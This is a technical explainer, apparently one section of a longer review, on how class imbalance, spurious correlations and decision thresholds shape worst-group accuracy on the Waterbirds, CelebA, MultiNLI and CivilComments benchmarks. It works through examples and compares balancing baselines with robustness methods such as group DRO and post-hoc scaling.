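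The measure also exaggerates the gap between Waterbirds and the other datasets, because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the correlation when the correlation is weak. Yang and colleagues list a second measure, Cramér's V, which also runs from 0 to 1 and equals the absolute value of the correlation coefficient for a two-by-two table. It is 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA, 0.25 for MultiNLI and 0.19 for their version of CivilComments. The order is the same, but Waterbirds scores less than three times as high as CelebA on Cramér's V, compared with six times as high on the first measure.

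### Which shift does each dataset contain?

The shift types in the table come from Yang and colleagues, who define four. Spurious correlation is an association between attribute and class that is present in the training data but absent from the test data. Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are rare in training but not in testing, and class imbalance means the same for classes. Attribute generalization means that some attribute values never appear in training. None of the four datasets here has this last type.

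The definition of spurious correlation, taken literally, fits only Waterbirds, where half of each test class is on each background. In CelebA, the association between gender and blond hair is nearly the same in the test set as in the training set, with 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men blond in the test set. This departure from the definition matters little for WGA, which doesn't depend on how common each group is in the test set.

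MultiNLI's entry is more surprising. Yang and colleagues assign it only attribute imbalance, but researchers routinely use it as a benchmark for spurious correlations, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes negation as spuriously correlated with contradiction. Both descriptions fit the counts. Negation is associated with contradiction, but the association is small when averaged over the dataset, and the rarity of negation is the larger skew.

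How large a skew must be to count is partly a matter of judgment. Yang and colleagues list normalized mutual information for ten datasets, and any cut-off between 0.04 and 0.11 reproduces their spurious-correlation labels for all ten. But their class-imbalance labels don't match any cut-off on normalized class entropy, because they label a dataset with a value of 0.98 as imbalanced but not another with 0.97.

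The attribute imbalance label also fits one version of CivilComments better than the other. It suits the version with eight identities, which each make up 4% to 24% of the examples in SubpopBench. It suits the merged version less well, because 40% of comments there mention an identity. That split is about as even as the one between men and women in CelebA, which does not get the label. The distinction matters in practice because Yang and colleagues found that existing methods raised WGA under spurious correlation and class imbalance but hardly at all under attribute imbalance.

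### What equal classes do to the groups

Subsampling to equal classes keeps every example of the smallest class and a random selection of the same size from each other class. The selection is random within a class, so on average it leaves the mix of attributes inside that class unchanged. With *k* classes, a group's new share of the data is

$$\text{share after balancing} = \frac{1}{k}\,P(a \mid y)$$

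where $P(a \mid y)$ is the fraction of class *y* that has attribute *a*. Men are 5.7% of the blond faces in CelebA. Once blond faces make up half of the data, blond men make up half of 5.7%, or 2.9%. Upsampling and upweighting give each group the same effective share without discarding anything.

| Dataset | Group | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 73.0% | 47.5% |
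| | Landbird on water | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| | Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| | Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| CelebA | Not blond, woman | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| | Not blond, man | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| | Blond, woman | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| | Blond, man | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CivilComments (merged) | Not toxic, no identity | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| | Not toxic, identity | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| | Toxic, identity | 6.6% | 29.1% |
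| | Toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 20.9% |

MultiNLI is missing from the table because its classes are already almost equal in size. Balancing them exactly removes 309 of its 206,175 training pairs and changes each group's share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Hill and colleagues point out that class balancing always balances the groups to some degree, because each group lies inside one class, but it can still make an individual small group smaller. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land doubles, while the share of landbirds on water, which belong to the larger class, falls by a third. Subsampling cuts the landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues note that, in general, balancing classes shrinks any small group inside the larger class. CelebA has no such group, since people who are not blond are split almost evenly between women and men.

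Balancing the classes in CivilComments also changes the smallest group, which becomes harmless comments that mention an identity. These are the comments that a biased filter would wrongly flag.

Treating the groups themselves as categories and computing their normalized entropy gives a single number for how even they are.

| Dataset | Largest group ÷ smallest, before | After | Normalized entropy of groups, before | After | Normalized mutual information, before | After |
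|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62 | 19 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| CelebA | 52 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MultiNLI | 44 | 44 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| CivilComments (merged) | 12 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Class imbalance is a good proxy for group imbalance in only one of the four datasets, CivilComments. Groups of equal size would have a normalized entropy of 1. Balancing the classes closes 94% of the gap to 1 in CivilComments, 31% in CelebA, 23% in Waterbirds and none in MultiNLI.

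Even there, the result depends on merging the identities. In the SubpopBench version, which has sixteen groups, balancing the classes reduces the ratio of the largest group to the smallest from 31 to about 7. Toxic comments that mention other religions rise from 0.7% to 1.9% of the examples, still well below an equal share of 6.25%. The groups remain unequal because some identities are mentioned more often than others, and balancing the classes does little to change that.

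The last two columns of the table show that balancing classes does not weaken the link between attribute and class. In CelebA, normalized mutual information nearly doubles, while the odds of being blond stay 15 times as high for women as for men, because subsampling treats women and men of the same class alike. Balancing makes the class less certain when gender is unknown, since the share of faces that are not blond falls from 85% to 50%.

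After class balancing, 65% of the women in CelebA and 11% of the men are blond, so the best prediction from gender alone changes from "not blond" for everyone to "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man. That rule is right on 71% of the balanced training faces, but its WGA is zero. Similarly, 61% of the CivilComments comments that mention an identity are toxic after balancing, so the best prediction from the mention alone becomes "toxic". A model trained on balanced classes may still not rely on gender or identity mentions, but balancing does not itself discourage this reliance.

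The four datasets pose different problems, although researchers score them all with WGA. Waterbirds combines a very strong correlation with a moderate shortage of one class. CelebA has a larger shortage of one class and a weaker correlation that affects almost only blond men. In MultiNLI, the difficulty is a rare attribute value, and class imbalance plays no part. In the merged CivilComments, class imbalance accounts for nearly all of the group imbalance. Averaging WGA over the four datasets mixes these problems, and a method that only equalizes classes can do well on one without addressing the others.

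In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) cited the widely differing class and group ratios as a reason to build datasets in which they could set the two separately. In one series they remade Waterbirds with equal classes, keeping 1,800 birds of each class on the matching background and 200 to 800 on the other. Normalized mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.11 across this series. In a second series they fixed the two groups of one class at 200 and 1,400 images and made the other class up to three times as large. With such comparisons, researchers can attribute a change in WGA to one type of imbalance, which the original four datasets do not allow.

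### A strong association need not be easy to learn

All of these measures use only the labels. Suppose someone replaced every water background in Waterbirds with one shade of gray and every land background with an almost identical shade. The group counts and the normalized mutual information of 0.67 would stay the same, but a network would find the background much harder to use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out how well a model can infer the attribute from the input, which matters because a model cannot exploit a correlation with an attribute it fails to detect. They expect most of the attributes in their datasets, such as backgrounds and words, to be easy to infer.

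The toy problem in Idrissi and colleagues' paper separates how well a feature predicts the class from how quickly the classifier learns it. The genuine feature has a correlation of 1 with the class, and the spurious feature has a correlation of only 0.8. Each feature also has a scaling factor that controls how quickly the classifier learns it. The spurious feature's factor is four times the genuine feature's, so ordinary training favored the spurious feature. Changing the scaling factors would change which feature the classifier learns first without changing any class, attribute or group counts.

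Scores on the real benchmarks do not follow mutual information either. Idrissi and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary training reached a WGA of 85.5% on Waterbirds, 79.7% on CelebA, 67.6% on MultiNLI and 61.3% on CivilComments, so the datasets with the strongest association had the highest scores. Yang and colleagues (2023) tuned their models without attribute labels and got a different order, with CelebA last at 57.6%, but Waterbirds was again first, at 69.1%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in more than their attributes. For example, judging whether a comment is toxic may be harder than telling a waterbird from a landbird.

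Mutual information also cannot identify which of two features is misleading. *FiLoRA* (2026), which proposes a way to control which features a model relies on, ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the label on several other datasets. Some of the highest-ranked groups were mostly spurious. The background in Waterbirds would also rank high, and it is the wrong feature to use only because the task is to classify the bird.

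## Why can correcting class proportions alone raise worst-group accuracy?

Blond people are rare in CelebA's training data, so a classifier trained on it needs stronger evidence to predict "blond" than to predict "not blond". Correcting the class proportions lowers the evidence required for "blond". The classifier then predicts "blond" more often for both women and men, so its accuracy on blond men, usually the worst group, goes up even if it relies on gender as much as before.

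### Three terms in one score

The formula of Yang and colleagues, with its factors for the core features, the attribute and the class, follows from Bayes' theorem if the core features and the attribute together describe the image completely. It becomes simpler when it compares two classes. Dividing the probability of "blond" by the probability of "not blond" cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

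$$\log\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid x)}{P(\text{not}\mid x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid \text{blond})}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid \text{not})}}_{\text{core term}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid \text{blond}, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid \text{not}, x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute term}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{blond})}{P(\text{not})}}_{\text{class term}}$$

"Blond" is the better guess when the sum is above zero. The core term and the attribute term vary from image to image, but the class term is the same for every image. With CelebA's class ratio of 5.71 to 1, the class term is −log 5.71, or −1.74, so the evidence from hair and gender together has to exceed 1.74 for "blond" to be the better guess. With equal classes, it would only have to exceed zero.

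Changing the class term therefore only moves the decision threshold. The attribute term stays the same because class balancing does not change the proportions of women and men within each class.

A real network only approximates these probabilities, and training it on rebalanced data can also change the features it learns. The formula gives the effect of the class term alone.

### A worked example

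Suppose the hair evidence is normally distributed with mean +2 for blond people and −2 for everyone else, and with standard deviation 2 in both groups. (With these values, a score of 1 shifts the log odds by 1, as the formula requires.) Suppose also that the model adds 1 to the score of every woman, subtracts 1 from the score of every man, and subtracts 1.74 from everyone's score because of the class ratio. The 1.74 comes from CelebA, and the other numbers are invented.

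The average score of a blond man is 2 − 1 − 1.74 = −0.74, which is 0.37 standard deviations below the threshold of zero. The model's accuracy on blond men is the part of the distribution above the threshold:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-1-1.74}{2}\right) = \Phi(-0.37) = 36\%$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table repeats the calculation for every group and each way of removing the attribute and class terms. Precision and average accuracy use the group shares in CelebA's training set.

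| | All terms kept | Attribute term removed | Class term removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 74% | 55% | 93% | 84% |
| Blond men | 36% | 55% | 69% | 84% |
| Non-blond women | 91% | 97% | 69% | 84% |
| Non-blond men | 99% | 97% | 93% | 84% |
| **WGA** | **36%** | **55%** | **69%** | **84%** |
| Precision of "blond" | 72% | 76% | 46% | 48% |
| Average accuracy | 92% | 91% | 82% | 84% |

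Removing the class term raises WGA from 36% to 69%, even though the model still adds 1 for women and subtracts 1 for men. Removing the attribute term instead, so that the model ignores gender, raises WGA only to 55%. A method that only corrected the class proportions would therefore rank higher on a leaderboard than one that only eliminated the reliance on gender.

No single threshold can raise worst-group accuracy above 69% in this example. Blond men and non-blond women are now tied for worst, and moving the threshold in either direction raises accuracy for one group and lowers it for the other. Gaining the remaining 15 points, from 69% to 84%, requires a model that scores women and men with the same hair color alike, or that corrects for the difference.

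Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. In their theorem, worst-group error is Φ of half the classifier's reliance on spurious features minus half its reliance on core features, both measured in the network's internal representation. The formula has no class term, so the error can be reduced only by relying less on spurious features or more on core features, and their training method aims to do both. On a dataset with unequal classes, shifting the threshold can also reduce the error, so a high score on CelebA supports the theory less than it would if the classes were equal.

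### The gap between women and men

Like WGA, the difference in accuracy between two groups of the same class can change even when the model's reliance on the attribute does not. In the example, removing the class term shrinks the gap between blond women and blond men from 38 points to 24 and widens the gap among people who are not blond from 8 points to 24, while the model's use of gender stays constant.

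Both changes come from the shape of the normal curve. A fixed shift in score moves many more people across the threshold when the threshold is near the middle of a group's distribution than when it is far into the tail. With the class term in place, most non-blond people are so far below the threshold that gender rarely changes their predicted class.

Converting each accuracy back into a normal quantile removes this distortion. The quantile is the number of standard deviations between the group's mean and the threshold. It is 0.63 for blond women and −0.37 for blond men before the class term is removed, and 1.5 and 0.5 afterwards. The difference is 1.0 both times, and also 1.0 among people who are not blond, because gender shifts the score by 2 and the standard deviation is 2. The conversion assumes that scores in the two groups are normal with the same spread, which the tester would have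 to check on a real network.

### What happens to precision

WGA measures only recall, so it misses much of the harm from lowering the threshold. In the example, removing the class term reduces precision for "blond" from 72% to 46%, so more than half of the people the model labels blond are not blond. Ignoring gender as well raises precision by only 2 points, so the low precision is mostly due to the threshold and the rarity of blond people.

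This matches the negative correlation that Yang and colleagues found between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class. They call the correlation alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

Their own detailed results for Waterbirds show that the trade-off is not universal. When attribute labels were available for training and validation, ERM had a WGA of 69.1% and a worst-case precision of 60.7%. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, achieved 91.0% and 77.5%, respectively. Across the 19 methods listed, the correlation between the two measures is about +0.8.

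In the worked example, lowering the threshold raises WGA but cuts precision, whereas removing the attribute term alone raises WGA from 36% to 55% and precision from 72% to 76%. A lower threshold therefore does not easily explain a rise in both. Both could rise because the network relies less on the background or because it recognizes birds better.

Changing the threshold can also distort a worst-group score downward. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to test a method that sets separate thresholds for demographic groups to equalize their error rates. Accuracy in the worst group fell by 13.3 points, but the drop was 3.2 points when measured in balanced accuracy, the average of a group's recall on the two classes. Tomar's groups are combinations of race and sex and contain both classes, unlike the groups in Waterbirds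 or CelebA, but the comparison suggests how much of a change in accuracy can come from the threshold.

### Balancing the classifier or the features

If class balancing works mainly through the threshold, it should matter in the final classifier, which turns features into class scores, and not in the layers that produce the features. Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, training each in three ways: ordinary training, balanced sampling, and upweighting of small groups or classes. They then averaged the change in WGA over datasets with the same dominant type of shift.

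| Dominant shift | Gain from balancing the features | Gain from balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Unless they state otherwise, Yang and colleagues report results without attribute labels, and in that setting their balancing methods balance classes. The gain of 8.1 points on spurious-correlation datasets therefore appears to come from equalizing classes in the final classifier. The zero gain on attribute-imbalance datasets is consistent with this, since MultiNLI is one of them and its classes are already equal.

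This is good evidence about where the gain arises, but it does not isolate the effect of the threshold. Retraining can change the classifier's weight on every feature, including features that encode gender or background. Class balancing also changes the group proportions, and Hill and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of class-balanced last-layer retraining mainly to that change. A cleaner test would change only the threshold.

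### Moving the threshold of a finished model

Logit adjustment does this. A logit is the raw score that a network computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract a multiple of the logarithm of each class's share of the training data:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\big[f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y\big]$$

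Here $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class *y*, $\pi_y$ is the class's share and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1 and accurate probabilities, the subtraction removes the class term exactly. For CelebA, this means predicting "blond" when its estimated probability exceeds 14.9%, the share of blond faces, instead of 50%.

Menon and colleagues show that this rule is optimal for balanced error, the average of the error rates on the classes. The optimal prediction depends on how likely the image is under each class, not on how common the classes are. Neural networks often produce inaccurate probabilities, so in practice τ needs tuning on held-out data. The correction can also go into the training loss, where it makes the network separate rare classes from common ones by a wider margin.

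Menon and colleagues trace the τ = 1 version of this threshold adjustment to work on binary classifiers from the 1990s and early 2000s. None of that work was meant to deal with spurious correlations, and balanced error does not take groups into account, so any improvement in WGA from such a correction is informative.

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measured the improvement by taking a network trained with ERM, multiplying its score for each class by a constant, and picking the class with the highest product. They searched for the constants that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels, which took a few seconds, and then applied them to the test set. If the scores are probabilities, multiplying them is the same as adding constants to the logits. With two classes, this scaling can't change the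 order in which the network ranks images from least to most likely to be blond.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with scaling | Group DRO | Share of group DRO's gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5% | 82.8% | 88.4% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 45% |
| CivilComments | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 83% |

On CelebA, two constants chosen after training recovered nine tenths of the improvement that group DRO achieved with attribute labels for the entire training set. The comparison slightly favors ERM, because only ERM has an optimized threshold. If group DRO's threshold is also optimized, the recovered shares are 88%, 41% and 77%. These figures are rough, since each score is an average of three runs and ERM's WGA had a standard deviation of over 6 points on CelebA and CivilComments.

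The differences between datasets are roughly what one would expect from the group counts. CelebA and CivilComments have the rarest classes, and their attributes are only weakly associated with the class. In Waterbirds, the background nearly determines the class, and it misleads the model about birds in both classes. Lowering the threshold for "waterbird" helps the model classify waterbirds on land but makes it more likely to misclassify landbirds on water.

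#### Giving every method its best threshold

Seo and Han also applied scaling to networks that other methods had trained. This makes the comparison fairer than usual, because no method benefits merely from a more favorable threshold. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | WGA | WGA with scaling |
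|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| Class subsampling | No | 65.7% | 80.8% |
| Class upweighting | No | 70.6% | 82.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 88.6% | 90.0% |

Before scaling, Just Train Twice is 41 points ahead of ERM. After scaling, Just Train Twice, class upweighting and ERM are level. Learning from Failure, another method without attribute labels, also gives more weight to examples that are hard for a biased model, but it scored 78.7% after scaling, below ERM. Seo and Han describe class upweighting as one point on the curve produced by scaling an ordinary ERM model. The methods that used attribute labels in training still lead by 5 to 7 points.

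Choosing the threshold that maximizes WGA lowers average accuracy. In Seo and Han's results, scaling ERM with constants chosen for WGA lowered its average accuracy from 95.5% to 92.2%. Group DRO did better on both measures, with an average accuracy of 93.2%. The paper's main table lists scaled ERM with an average accuracy of 95.8%, but that figure comes from different constants, chosen to maximize average accuracy, which give a WGA of only 45.0%.

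Seo and Han compared methods over the whole range of thresholds using robust coverage, their term for the area under the curve of the best WGA available at each level of average accuracy. On CelebA it was 83.0% for ERM, 82.9% for class upweighting, 77.3% for Just Train Twice and 87.3% for Group DRO. Just Train Twice was worse than ERM by this measure, although its WGA before scaling was more than twice as high.

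Seo and Han point out that scaling leaves the bias in a network's features, and they suggest that existing training methods may also leave it there and mostly adjust predictions. Their CelebA results support this suggestion well for the methods that train without attribute labels, but less well for group DRO, because a single threshold does not explain its remaining lead.

Scaling also needs attribute labels, but only to choose the constants. With 10% of CelebA's validation set, WGA was still 82.4%. With 1%, or about 200 faces, it was 79.2% but varied by 10 points between runs. Such variation is expected, since a sample that small contains about two blond men.

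### One threshold or several?

In the worked example, no single threshold could raise WGA above 69%. But lowering the threshold by 1 for men and raising it by 1 for women cancels the attribute term, and every group reaches 84% accuracy.

In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found that the logits of real networks trained with ERM on CelebA and Waterbirds differ between groups by a consistent shift, much like the constant that the example adds for women and subtracts for men. They therefore used a validation set to choose a separate threshold for each attribute value. The corrected ERM models were competitive with models from methods that change the training.

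Seo and Han got a similar result without knowing the attribute of the test images. They trained a second network to predict the attribute, which is gender in CelebA and background in Waterbirds, and applied a different set of constants for each predicted value. WGA rose to 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, both at least as high as with group DRO. In another variant, they sorted the images into 20 clusters by their features and chose constants for each cluster, which gave 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds.

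These systems still use the attribute. A classifier with separate thresholds for women and men uses gender explicitly, in addition to any use the network already makes of it, and the two uses cancel out.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) applies the same idea to logits. It trains a classifier to predict the group instead of the class, corrects each group's logit by the logarithm of that group's share of the data, and then combines the groups that belong to one class. The correction removes both the class imbalance and the attribute's association with the class, while ordinary logit adjustment removes only the imbalance. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) also rescales a finished model's predictions, but learns the scaling constants from held-out data so that the model performs well under a range of class or group proportions.

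Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, also find that thresholds matter more than training on newer networks, though for coverage rather than accuracy. They studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the set contains the right label, and they chose the threshold to make it 90%. In one setting on Waterbirds, a single threshold gave 89% coverage overall but 51% for waterbirds on land.

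Octadion and colleagues compared up to five training methods on features from four networks, including the image-text model CLIP and the self-supervised model DINOv2. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by as much as 36 percentage points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with a separate threshold for each group.

That result is limited evidence of accuracy, because separate thresholds ensure coverage even for a poor model, which can reach the target by returning both labels more often. Better training still tended to make the prediction sets smaller and so more useful. The calibration data had equal numbers of each class, so class imbalance in calibration did not cause the differences between groups in this study.

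### When a lower threshold is worth having

The gain from rebalancing is still real. The model finds more of the rare class, which in many applications is its purpose. If missing a case of a disease is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a classifier that minimizes total errors has the wrong threshold, and correcting it helps patients whether or not the features improve.

In the worked example, removing the class term reduces missed blond people from 43 to 12 per 1,000 faces but increases false alarms from 41 to 163. That is about four extra false alarms for each miss avoided, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

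More generally, if a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, total harm is lowest when the model predicts "blond" at any probability above 1/(1 + *c*). Removing CelebA's class term is the best choice for *c* = 5.7, but that ratio reflects how many blond celebrities the collectors happened to include, and nothing about hair color makes it the right one. Menon and colleagues note that logit adjustment extends easily to errors that are weighted differently, which would let users set the threshold by how bad each mistake is instead of by class counts.

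The relative harm of the two kinds of error justifies a lower threshold, but that does not mean the model treats the groups alike. In the example, the correction raises the share of non-blond women labeled "blond" from 9% to 31%, and the share of non-blond men from 1% to 7%. Before the correction, the model's reliance on gender led mainly to missed blond men, and now it leads equally to false alarms about women. In CivilComments, the corresponding false alarms would be harmless comments that mention an identity and are labeled toxic.

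## How do simple balancing baselines compare with robustness methods?

If much of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from correcting class proportions, simple balancing should score nearly as well as methods designed for robustness. Idrissi and colleagues compared the two on all four datasets in 2021. Balancing the groups using attribute labels matched group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI. Among methods that don't use attribute labels, upsampling the small class did about as well as Just Train Twice.

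### The 2021 experiment

Idrissi and colleagues tested seven methods: ERM, Just Train Twice, group DRO, subsampling by class and by group, and upsampling by class and by group. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and the pretrained language model BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings not learned in training, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. They trained with each combination five times, for a total of 7,000 runs.

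Each method's hyperparameters and training checkpoint were chosen for the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the validation set. Computing WGA requires attribute labels, so even the methods that train without these labels used them for model selection, which affects the scores substantially.

Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model for a short time and records the set *E* of training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model in which each of those examples counts λ times:

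$$\min_\theta \; \lambda \sum_{i\in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on the easiest pattern, so its errors should mostly be examples that break that pattern, such as blond men or waterbirds on land.

However, errors are also concentrated in a rare class. Suppose the first model on CelebA has the same error rates as the biased classifier in the earlier worked example: 26% for blond women, 64% for blond men, 9% for other women and 1% for other men. About half of its errors are then on blond faces, although only 15% of the training faces are blond. With λ = 50, a value Idrissi and colleagues tried, blond faces make up more than 40% of the weighted training set, and men rise from 6% to about 12% of the blond faces. In this example, Just Train Twice does most of what class balancing does and also partly corrects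 the gender imbalance among blond faces.

The table gives test WGA in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
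| Class upsampling | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Group upsampling | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

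Class upsampling beats ERM by 6.2 points on CivilComments, 3.2 on CelebA, 0.6 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MultiNLI. Across these datasets, the gain increases with class imbalance, as expected if class upsampling works by correcting class proportions. However, only the CivilComments gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Gaps of two or three points in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another, as the MultiNLI results show. MultiNLI's classes are already almost equal in size, so class subsampling trains on practically the same data as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. ERM's five best settings scored between 65.6% and 67.6%, and class subsampling's scored between 56.2% and 64.9%. Differences this large can apparently come from the settings each search happened to draw and from chance in training.

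Class upsampling leads Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from CelebA, where Just Train Twice varied most between runs. On the other three datasets, the two methods average 73.9% and 73.6%. Just Train Twice also has six hyperparameters to tune, while class upsampling has four, so 50 random draws cover its possible settings more thinly. It is safest to conclude that the two perform about equally, which agrees with Seo and Han's later finding that they reach almost the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA when each uses its best threshold. Class upsampling is faster, taking 39 minutes per pass through the data compared with 74 for Just Train Twice.

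Methods with attribute labels do better, and among them the balancing baselines again perform well. Excluding MultiNLI, group subsampling averages 82.2%, while group upsampling and group DRO both average 81.3%. On Waterbirds, group subsampling trains on only 56 images from each group, 224 in all, and has the highest Waterbirds score in the table.

### Why does group DRO lead on MultiNLI?

Group DRO's lead in the overall average comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing could not have helped there, but group balancing could have, because entailments with negation make up only 0.7% of the training pairs.

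Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude an adjustment for MultiNLI. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway to be accurate. Balancing the groups completely removes the link between negation and contradiction, but subsampling discards most of the data. Upsampling has a similar effect if training stops early, because training never reaches many of the examples in the large groups. Group DRO can instead shift its group weights gradually.

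Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 MultiNLI pairs, or 4.4% of the training set. But it keeps about the same fraction of Waterbirds (4.7%) and even less of CelebA (3.4%), and it performs about as well as group DRO on both. Data loss can therefore explain the weaker MultiNLI result only if it does more harm there. That is plausible, since judging whether one sentence follows from another is harder than recognizing blond hair, but the experiment does not test it.

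Group upsampling is a better test, because it loses much less. After *k* random draws from a group of *N* examples, a model has seen on average

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

different ones. The best group-upsampling model for MultiNLI trained for about two epochs, or passes through the data. If an epoch has as many draws as there are training pairs, the model saw about 64% of the largest group, whereas group subsampling keeps only 2% of it. Yet the two methods scored 69.6% and 68.9%. If lost data were the main problem, upsampling should have come out well ahead, unless something else held it back. One candidate is repetition, since upsampling showed the model each entailment with negation about 45 times.

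Giving every group the same weight may instead be the problem. After group balancing, half of the training pairs contain negation, up from 7%. Contradictions with negation get as much weight as entailments with negation, even though the misleading clue makes them easier to classify. Group DRO gives weight to whichever groups currently have a high loss, whatever their size. This explanation is close to what Idrissi and colleagues mean by flexibility, but it does not depend on lost data. Checking it would require group DRO's final weights, which they do not report. They illustrate their own explanation with a single sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked.

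Later results also put group DRO ahead on MultiNLI, but by less. Park and colleagues reprint scores from Yang and colleagues, apparently from runs in which every method could use attribute labels. Group DRO has 76.0%, group upsampling 72.3% and ERM 66.8%, so the lead is 3.7 points instead of 8.4. Group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI depends on knowing which sentences contain negation. When Yang and colleagues withheld these attribute labels, group DRO could only shift weight between classes, and it scored 64.1%, slightly below ERM.

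### Why did class subsampling fail on CivilComments?

On CivilComments, class subsampling scored 51.2%, 10 points below ERM and 16 below class upsampling. Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it. They suggest it may do poorly because the worst group has so few examples that subsampling could easily miss them all.

The counts rule this out, because class subsampling keeps every toxic comment and a random 12.8% of the non-toxic ones, which leaves over 11,000 comments in each of the four merged groups.

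| Group | All training comments | After class subsampling | After group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | about 18,960 | 12,731 |
| Not toxic, identity | 90,337 | about 11,560 | 12,731 |
| Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 12,731 | 12,731 |
| **Total** | **269,038** | **61,030** | **50,924** |
| **WGA** | **61.3%** | **51.2%** | **71.8%** |

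Even the smallest of the sixteen finer groups, harmless comments that mention other religions, would keep about 710 of its 5,541 comments. The smaller overall training set can't be the reason either, because group subsampling discards about 10,000 more comments and scores 20 points higher.

On Waterbirds, the rare birds' share of the data seems to matter more than their number. Class subsampling and group subsampling both keep about 56 landbirds on water, but class subsampling scores 82.4% and group subsampling scores 89.1%. Group subsampling also removes some 1,000 more landbirds on land and 1,000 more waterbirds on water.

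The share of toxic comments in each group might also explain the CivilComments results. After class subsampling, 61% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 40% of those that do not. A model can still gain by treating an identity as a sign of toxicity, and with equal classes it no longer strongly favors "not toxic" by default. Harmless comments that mention an identity would then probably be the worst group. Group subsampling makes both shares 50%, so the mention of an identity no longer helps predict toxicity.

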